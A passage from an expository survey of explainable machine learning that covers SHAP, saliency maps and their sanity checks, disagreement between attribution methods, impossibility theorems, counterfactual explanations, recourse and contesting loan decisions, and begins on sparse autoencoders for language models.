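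Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three yes/no features require 8 model outputs, and twenty require more than a million. One shortcut averages over a random selection of orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. The largest weights go to combinations that contain almost all or almost none of the applicant's own values. With twenty features, a combination with one of her values has nearly 50,000 times the weight of one with ten. Deep SHAP is faster for neural networks because it calculates values for small parts of the network and combines them layer by layer.

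### Gradients and saliency maps

A photograph can give a network hundreds of thousands of inputs, one or more for every pixel. Researchers usually display the inputs' scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with high scores. The simplest map uses the gradient, which is how fast the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

If the three answers in the loan formula could vary smoothly, the gradient for the refused applicant would be 0.10 for the job, 0.20 for the debt and 0.10 for credit history, the same as the narrow LIME fit. One weakness of gradients is that they can be close to zero when a network is already sure of its answer, even for the pixels that made it sure. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one:

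score of input i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

Here x is the real input, b is the baseline and f is the model. If the baseline for the loan formula is the applicant who scores 0.90, the method gives −0.15 for the job and −0.25 for the debt, just as the Shapley calculation does. The baseline serves as the reference, so users again have to choose which one to use.

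Several other methods adjust the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which gives coarser regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps tend to be crisp.

### Checking maps against scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a simple edge detector produces pictures similar to saliency maps without using a network. A map that highlights the outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation for the label "bird" even if it doesn't depend on the network. They proposed two checks for saliency maps.

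In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same map for a properly trained network as for one with random weights or shuffled labels, the map cannot explain what the properly trained network learned.

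Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately, a change that a person looking at the picture could easily have missed.

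Later work made it less certain which methods pass the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. Developers still use the original check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to the maps of a new image classifier and found that they changed substantially when the weights did. This result is a reason not to reject the maps, but a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the network does with the image.

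### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The data scientists mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

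The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for more than one defendant. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendants' data, which had 7.

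Photographs produced both extremes of agreement between explanation methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, as the rows of the loan table do. In the tests on tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair gives slopes, which show how fast the output would change as a feature changes. The second gives contributions, which show how much a feature has moved the output from a baseline. For the refused applicant, credit history has a slope of 0.10 and a contribution of 0 or +0.10,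 depending on the reference.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* gives the same distinction as one reason LIME and SHAP diverge. When the researchers grouped people's ages into bands, SHAP's score for age tended to change along with the prediction, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. A linear fit can account for a general rise or fall in the output by changing its constant term, without changing the slope for age. The paper also considers the possibility that LIME's random variation hid the effect.

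Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind their numbers. The checklist would help, but some attributions still suit a given purpose better than others. If the applicant asks whether a steady job alone would get her a loan, her question has one right answer, and a bank that knows she is asking it can choose a method suited to it.

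People often choose between conflicting explanations by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 13 academics and 12 people from industry. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Krishna and colleagues called for better ways to measure the quality of explanations. However, some widely used measures give a damaged explanation a better score than an intact one, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They judge an explanation by how well they can rebuild the model's predictions from it.

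Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both give explanations that are irrelevant to what someone needs to know.

### The impossibility theorems

The applicant who expected 0.65 made a natural mistake about a simple formula. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for richer models, the attribution alone cannot protect her from such mistakes. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model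 is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and its output is 0.50 for an applicant and 0.60 on average for the reference group. A complete method must give income a score of −0.10, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's output or lower it, because completeness requires only that the input scores add up to the difference between her output and the average.

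Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. For any score and any behaviour near the applicant, they could construct a model that has both. This requires a model class flexible enough to include such models, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that includes cases not near the applicant.

No rule for reading the scores is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to detect whether a model responds to a particular feature. A rule guaranteed to flag at least 80 per cent of the models that do cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 20 per cent of those that do not. The auditor could offer the same guarantee by ignoring the scores and flagging models at random 80 per cent of the time.

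This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

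People do use attributions in ways that these results show to be risky. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on their measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of the models that respond to any of ten features, with no false alarms.

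### What the recipient already knows

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to more methods and found conditions under which attributions are informative. They start with all the models that the recipient thinks possible and that match the output she received, then remove those that do not match the explanation. The explanation is informative if removing these models leaves fewer possible patterns of predictions on other cases.

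By this test, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees with no limit on their depth, and gradients are uninformative about smooth functions with no limit on how sharply they bend. Collecting many explanations does not help, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny region. But SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows the tree's maximum depth, and gradients become informative if she knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

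The loan applicant's mistake fits this pattern. If she had known that the formula had no bonus for combinations, she could have read −0.15 as exactly what a steady job was worth. But the bank's formula was slightly more complicated than she assumed, and the bank could have prevented her mistake by telling her that job and debt interact. Günther and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations. They also note that dishonest providers can manipulate many attribution methods to misreport a model.

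The test is strict in counting only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. She may reasonably think that a bank's model is unlikely to behave erratically on cases close to hers. The test also leaves out what an attribution shows about the case itself. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, SHAP gives exactly what each feature contributed compared with the average. Günther and colleagues still class SHAP as uninformative when those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, because the contributions do not show how the model treats anyone else. The recipient needs that information if she wants to plan, but she may not need it if she only wants to know what counted against her.

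### Retraining and features that go together

Attributions can also change when a bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in Lean that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. A complete ranking here is one that orders every pair of features, which differs from completeness in the earlier theorem.

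The bank's two equally accurate formulas illustrate the proof. One gives points for low debt, and the other gives the same points for paying the rent on time. A faithful ranking puts debt above rent for the first formula and rent above debt for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it is unfaithful to one of them unless it ranks debt and rent equally, which makes it incomplete.

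Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They describe a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the bank retrains it 20 times on the same data, income may come out as the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Whether a refusal letter gives low income as the main reason would then depend partly on the random numbers used in training.

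Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models and average the attributions. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of two features changes less than 1 per cent of the time, and features that carry the same information are tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment. It is less suitable for the refused applicant, who has high debt but pays her rent on time, because a tie between debt and rent would misrepresent the formula the bank used, which ignored her rent.

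*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Group scores also remove the need to divide a bonus that depends on two features. When she is compared with the applicant who scored 0.90, her job and debt together get −0.40. This score is accurate, but it does not show her which of the two to work on.

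### Attributions as a tool for developers

Defenders of attributions reply that developers find them useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME explanations that highlighted the background. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

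The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time. The researchers had also planted an unusually obvious flaw. Their text example is closer to ordinary work. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94 per cent of the time on test data from the same source, but only 57 per cent of the time on web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose words to delete, and improved the classifier in about eleven minutes.

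These successes are compatible with the poor results on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. LIME scored whole patches of the wolf photographs, while the later tests concerned single pixels. The students also needed only a hint about where to look, which a developer can test by removing the snow and retraining the classifier. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions can be useful in this way, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as one signal among several in checking a model.

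A false hint could send an applicant in the wrong direction for months, whereas a developer would lose an afternoon. The applicant cannot retrain the bank's model and usually cannot run it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that LIME can reveal errors somewhere near a case but cannot show that the decision in that case was wrong, so she cannot rely on it to get her refusal overturned. If the bank let her change her answers and see the new score, she could learn in two tries that a steady job alone would give her a score of 0.60 and low debt alone 0.70.

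## Counterfactual explanations, and what they let people change or contest

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed a decision. An applicant who changes one answer at a time and watches the score is looking for this kind of explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they earned £45,000. The EU's Court of Justice has since pointed to information of this kind.

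Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand why it was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time. They thought counterfactuals could do all three without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings. Later authors have mostly doubted that a single counterfactual statement can serve all these purposes.

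### Finding the nearest approval

Training keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case, by making this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between x and x′. λ sets how heavily missing that score counts against x′. The computer raises λ and repeats the search until the model's score for x′ is close enough to y′.

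The applicant the bank refused has high debt and no steady job, and scores 0.50 when approval requires 0.65. A steady job alone would raise the score to 0.60, and low debt alone would raise it to 0.70. The squared term would rate these changes equally because both scores are 0.05 from the threshold, even though the bank would approve the applicant only with low debt. The table therefore counts only shortfalls, and it measures distance by the number of answers that change.

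| Change | Score | Shortfall | Distance | Sum if λ = 10 | Sum if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.225 | 2.25 |
| Steady job | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.025 | 1.25 |
| Low debt | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When λ is 10, changing nothing gives the smallest sum, because closeness still outweighs approval. When λ is 100, changing her debt to low gives the smallest sum. The bank can then tell her that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low and everything else had been the same.

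To put changes in features such as income and debt on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. If this deviation is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, earning £8,000 more counts as 1 and owing £4,000 less counts as 2. Adding up the scaled changes, rather than their squares, tends to give explanations that alter only one or two features.

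The counterfactuals this method produces depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With unscaled squared distance, the search returned impossible values, such as grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, and 0.3 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The researchers then allowed only 0 or 1 for race and switched to the scaled distance. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the nearest counterfactual with an average predicted grade was a white student with a score of 33.5.

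That result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But race may have affected a prediction even when the explanation doesn't change it, because a counterfactual shows only some of the features on which a decision depends.

The same search can go wrong in another way with photographs, where it tends to find an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Wachter and colleagues take this as a reminder that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

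### From explanation to recourse

An applicant refused a bank loan may want to know why, or what she can do to get one. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) calls the first answer a contrastive explanation and the second, which she needs for recourse, a consequential recommendation.

A counterfactual can explain a decision without offering recourse. "If you were younger, you would have got the loan" may be a good explanation, but nobody can act on it. People can change their credit score only indirectly, by repaying what they owe. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, point out that advice can also work without explaining anything. Suppose a model marks an applicant down heavily for her age and slightly for her debt, and paying off the debt would just get her over the threshold. A program that considers only features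 she can change will recommend paying it off without telling her that her age counted against her more, so recourse can hide bias.

In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) begin the moral case for recourse with people's need to plan. In their example, someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. They call recourse a "modally robust" good, meaning one that benefits people across many possible circumstances, as a real friend stays loyal when one's luck changes. A person has recourse only if she can rely on finding a way to reverse unfavourable decisions, so getting one refusal reversed by chance does not count. They add a Kantian argument that human dignity involves choosing and pursuing one's own ends, which people can hardly do if they cannot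 find out what a more favourable decision would take.

This matters most to people with little savings. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve finding that 46 per cent of US adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. For such people, "reduce your debt" may be useless advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore turn to the capability approach, first developed by the economist Amartya Sen, which judges people's situations by the opportunities they really have. On this approach, someone who is free to pay off a debt but lacks the money has no real opportunity to do so. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want recommendations to be feasible and varied, so that people can choose one that suits them.

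Sometimes every counterfactual explanation requires the same change. The five-term formula approves three kinds of applicant, all with low debt. If the refused applicant cannot reduce her debt, she has no recourse at this bank, however clearly it explains the refusal.

When a person could change a decision in several ways, somebody has to decide how much effort each would take. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a university applicant who can get in by raising either her exam score from 1,200 to 1,500 or her grade average from 3.0 to 3.6. If a tenth of a grade point takes as much effort as ten exam points, improving her grades takes as much effort as gaining 60 exam points, compared with the 300 she would need on the exam. (They give 600 instead of 60, apparently by mistake, which would make the exam the easier option.) The advice depends on this assumed ratio, which will be wrong for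 many people.

Features also affect one another. The bank's statement that low debt would have been enough is true only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant clears her debts by closing her oldest accounts and loses her long credit history, her score will be 0.60 and the bank will refuse her again. If she gets a steady job and uses the wages to pay off the debt, her score will be 0.90. Karimi and others have therefore argued for searching over actions instead of features, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

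Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored causes. They argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that people don't need them just to check their records for mistakes, since one wrong entry need not affect the others. This is a fair defence of using counterfactuals to find errors. It is not much help to someone deciding whether to close her oldest accounts, because doing so can change other entries in her record.

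### When the model changes

Reducing a debt may take years, and the bank may not keep its model that long. Suppose an applicant is refused when she has high debt and pays her rent late. She clears the debt, but the bank has meanwhile switched to the equally accurate formula that counts punctual rent instead. She has a long credit history but no steady job, so she scores 0.50, the same as before.

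*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that recommendations can become invalid over time, whether or not they come from a causal model. Decision thresholds also change. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) defines the reliability of recourse as the probability that people who follow the advice get the decision they hoped for. In its simulations, which covered nine settings and 50 rounds, recourse was rarely reliable.

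Other applicants are part of the reason. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) considers what happens when many people seek recourse from one provider with limited resources. If the bank can afford 100 loans and its advice helps 150 people reach the 0.65 threshold, it will have to turn some of them away or raise the threshold, even though the advice was correct for each person considered alone.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bank could keep using the old model for a refused applicant, or contractually promise her the loan if she makes the stated change by a certain date. Such a promise would give her something much closer to the dependable good that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe. But it could also oblige the bank to lend to people its newer model rates as bad risks, so few banks are likely to make one voluntarily.

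### Hidden assumptions and the power to choose

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine explanations that pick out a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that these explanations are useful only under four easily overlooked assumptions.

Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. A loan applicant who needs a higher income could ask for a pay rise, work longer hours or change jobs. But if the lender also counts time in the current job, changing jobs may hurt her application more than the extra pay helps it. She would not know this if the explanation never mentioned time in the job.

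The second is that the training data can show how a change in one feature compares with a change in another. In one lender's data, £5,000 of income may be equivalent to a year in the job, while in another's it may take £10,000. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for the applicant.

The third is that the explanation can leave out the rest of her life. Staying in a job to qualify for credit is bad advice if she needs to leave it for better health insurance. A higher income would help her in many ways besides getting the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even when it is not the nearest change.

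The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the decision is simply yes or no. A model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would move past the favoured range. Lenders also offer different interest rates, and the changes needed to get a cheap loan may differ from those needed to get an expensive one.

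A lender gains a lot of power from choosing which explanation to give. Suppose an applicant could get an expensive loan by earning more, or a cheap one by earning more and reducing her debt. The bank could mention only her income without saying anything false. She may well then conclude that the expensive loan is the best she can get, and the bank may make more money.

A well-meaning bank would need to know about a loan applicant's health, family and plans to choose the most useful explanation for her, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. The bank could instead show her many counterfactuals, or let her explore the model herself, but then she might learn enough to reconstruct it. If the model adds up one number for each of twenty yes/no features, 21 well-chosen queries that return the score are enough.

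They propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the decision subject's interest, as lawyers must for their clients. They also want research on what people do with the explanations they receive. Disclosure is the easiest of these to demand, but an applicant who knows that the lender always picks the nearest counterfactual still cannot see the others.

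### Denying that the decision was right

Someone who is refused a loan can seek recourse, which means accepting the decision, at least for practical purposes, and changing her circumstances. Or she can contest the decision by arguing that the bank was wrong about her as she already was. If she would have repaid the loan, advice to reduce her debt does not address her complaint, and following it could take years.

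Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and contesting a decision involve different incentives. Recourse is cooperative, because a bank that helps an applicant qualify may gain a customer, while contesting is adversarial, because a bank that helps her find its mistake may lose trust or face a claim. She also needs to know about features she can change for recourse, but about features such as race, sex and age, which she mostly can't change, to show discrimination. One counterfactual will therefore seldom serve both purposes, although Wachter and colleagues had hoped it would.

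Freiesleben and colleagues try to say exactly what an applicant would have to show to contest a loan refusal, judging the bank by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know who they are, so it instead lends to people whose chance of repaying, given their features, is high enough. An applicant can contest the refusal at four levels, and the highest gives her the strongest grounds for overturning it.

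| Level | What she would show | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her features, correctly recorded, justify a loan | Disagreement among equally good models; wrong data |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | Counterfactuals; Anchors |
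| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | LIME |

The top two levels can conflict. A bank may be right, given what it knew, to lend to a person with a 90 per cent chance of repaying, even if she later defaults. The bottom two give a refused applicant little to bargain with, because nearly every model is wrong about somebody, and a bank can admit this and still stand by its refusal.

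### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same application if the amount had been 38 higher, at 1,382.

Most people would say that two such similar applications should get the same answer. If so, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.50 and two people's true chances of repaying are 0.20 and 0.26. A model that doubles both figures refuses the first person at 0.40 and approves the second at 0.52. The first person's counterfactual looks suspicious, but the bank was right to refuse her, and its mistake was to approve the second person.

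LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, also indicated that asking for more money helped this applicant, though people expect it to hurt. If they are right and LIME's formula fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates for nearby cases must be wrong, but its decisions may all be right. Suppose that as income rises within a group of similar borrowers, their true chances of repaying rise from 0.55 to 0.65, while the model's estimates fall from 0.90 to 0.70. The model has the direction backwards, but the true chances and the estimates are all above 0.50, so everyone in the group rightly gets a loan.

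An Anchor is a short rule that nearly always determines the model's output for cases similar to the one in question. "High debt" is a perfect Anchor for refusal under the five-term formula, because nobody with high debt scores above 0.60. In the German data, a smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain kind of current account and wanted a loan for more than about 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a rule that might seem sensible, which accepts applicants for such long loans if they have enough savings. Ten applicants fit both rules, so if the second rule is correct, the tree wrongly refused those ten.

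Freiesleben and colleagues' case is less convincing for Anchors than for counterfactuals. If the sensible rule is correct and covers the applicant, then the bank was wrong about her and not just about someone similar. Their counterexample concerns a person whom the rule does not cover. Even so, the applicant's challenge depends mostly on the rule, and she would still have to persuade the bank that it is correct, because the Anchor only shows her that the model does not follow it.

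How much these limits matter depends on whether the applicant wants the decision reviewed or overturned. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. An applicant who finds that asking for 38 more would have got her the loan surely has a good reason to ask for a review, but she does not yet have a reason why the bank must lend to her.

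Discrimination is an exception. If the bank would have approved an applicant had she been white, with everything else the same, she can object to how it treated her even if the model's estimate was accurate. The counterfactual is direct evidence for her objection. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections of this kind, so their theorems do not count against hers.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

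Freiesleben and colleagues look beyond explanation methods for evidence about the applicant's case. The first kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give conflicting predictions about the same person. The Rashomon effect, which is also used to argue for simple models, makes such conflicts common.

Suppose the bank repeats its model-building procedure 100 times, varying only choices that it could just as reasonably have made differently, and 30 of the models would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. The 70 are wrong about her if approval is the right decision on her features, and the 30 are wrong if refusal is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

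The theorem assumes that the bank has recorded her features correctly and has no good reason to prefer the model it uses over the others. The bank must also draw the 100 models at random, without looking at her application. The sample only estimates the true shares, and on average it slightly understates the bound.

The 30 per cent applies to a model picked at random, but the applicant has already been refused by one of the 70. Those 70 are either all right about her or all wrong, and the theorem does not give the probability of either, so the chance that her refusal is a mistake could be lower or higher than 30 per cent. The bank could also let the 100 models vote, and she would still be refused. But the split does show that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which the bank ought to address.Unanimous refusal would not prove the bank right either, since all 100 models could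 share the same mistake.

The second kind of evidence shows that the bank used wrong data. The bank may have an old figure for her debts, or have recorded the debts of someone with the same name as hers. If she can prove that her debt is low, the bank's own formula gives her 0.70, and the bank should lend to her. Her argument relies on the formula being correct, which the bank can't easily deny while it uses the formula on everyone else. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used in a decision and to have what-if access, which lets a person enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's output for each.

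The third kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might have a relative who will guarantee the loan. Such evidence is usually the closest a rejected applicant can come to showing that she would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that, if predictions are ideal, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds for a threshold of one half. At 0.65 the number can rise because, to avoid bad loans, the bank refuses some people who will probably repay. But the argument only requires that the expected total of mistakes, weighted by how serious the bank considers each kind, does not rise, and this is still true at 0.65.

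In practice the bank will have no model that includes guarantors, so the applicant has to explain why the guarantee makes enough difference, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want an accurate decision, but admit that this is not true of many real disputes. They also accept that training extra models and reading people's submissions would cost money, but argue that an institution that cannot afford to let people contest its decisions may not be justified in automating them.

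### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote reach similar recommendations by asking which mistakes a counterfactual would bring to light. They consider three.

A counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination, but the person affected may never receive the right one. In one of their examples, the smallest change that would have got a man called Kenji a job is another year's experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though it is not the nearest counterfactual. Discrimination is harder to find when it depends on a combination of features. A woman who is not white might still have been rejected if she had been a white woman or a man who is not white, but hired if she had been a white man. With ten yes/no features that an employer should not use, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

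Sometimes a person needs more than the right counterfactual to contest a decision. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm because of a personality test. He could have learned from a counterfactual explanation that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the result and did not affect his work.

A model may also learn a pattern that is generally sound but does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him good reason to think the model is wrong about him, provided he knows enough medicine to see why.

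Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find plain errors in the data. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, she will discover the error only if her explanation happens to mention that ratio and gives a target she already meets. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to test their own counterfactuals on the model repeatedly. Behm could check whether a different personality result, and then a different race, would have changed the decision, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a PhD. The employer would no longer choose the explanation, a power that worried Barocas and colleagues. The number of queries would have to be limited, because unlimited queries could expose the model or other people's data.

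People who can request only a limited number of counterfactual explanations can easily waste them. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject with a patient who has a headache and knows her own habits, but not which of them matter. A good doctor knows what to ask, and they suggest that case workers, which Vredenburgh also proposed, could do the same if they knew the model, the field and earlier disputes. They accept that this would be expensive, and that people who are already well off would find it easiest to use what they learned to game the system.

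Both papers conclude that giving someone a counterfactual does not by itself make a decision contestable. Both support letting people check their data and query the model a limited number of times, and both accept evidence that doesn't explain the decision, such as a measure of how uncertain the model is about a particular person. The main difference is that Huang and Grote want people to have enough evidence to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want them to have enough to win it.

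The difference would matter to people the bank wrongly refused after a recent house move. Suppose a case worker noticed the pattern and told one of them to rerun her application as if she had not moved. If the model then approved her, she would have a strong case for a review. To win the review, she would still need to show that moving had not made her less likely to repay.

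## Explaining large neural networks and language models

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches work best when a model takes a short list of features that people recognise, such as debt or a recent house move. Many large neural networks don't take such a list. Some take the pixels of a photograph, while language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take ordinary text.

Suppose a benefits office has a language model read a claimant's 300-word letter and write a decision, and the model refuses the claim. Most of the words mean little by themselves, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence. An exact Shapley calculation would need the model's output for every combination of kept and deleted words, and the number of combinations has 91 digits. The nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the letter that would reverse the decision, might be moving a comma, which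 would give the claimant no reason for the refusal.

A language model's output is also harder to explain. A credit model returns one score, which an explanation method can divide among the inputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a written decision of 200 words involves at least 200 predictions. The same model may also be used for unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem or adding up a column of figures.

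A language model, unlike a credit-scoring model, can describe in writing how it reached an answer. Some researchers treat this description as the explanation, while others look inside the network for the steps that produced the answer.

### Splitting activations into features

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron, the unit that produces one of the numbers, typically responds to several unrelated concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

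A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It describes the activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. In a standard version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Here x is the list of activations and f_i is the non-negative strength of feature i. Each feature has a fixed pattern of activations, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty.

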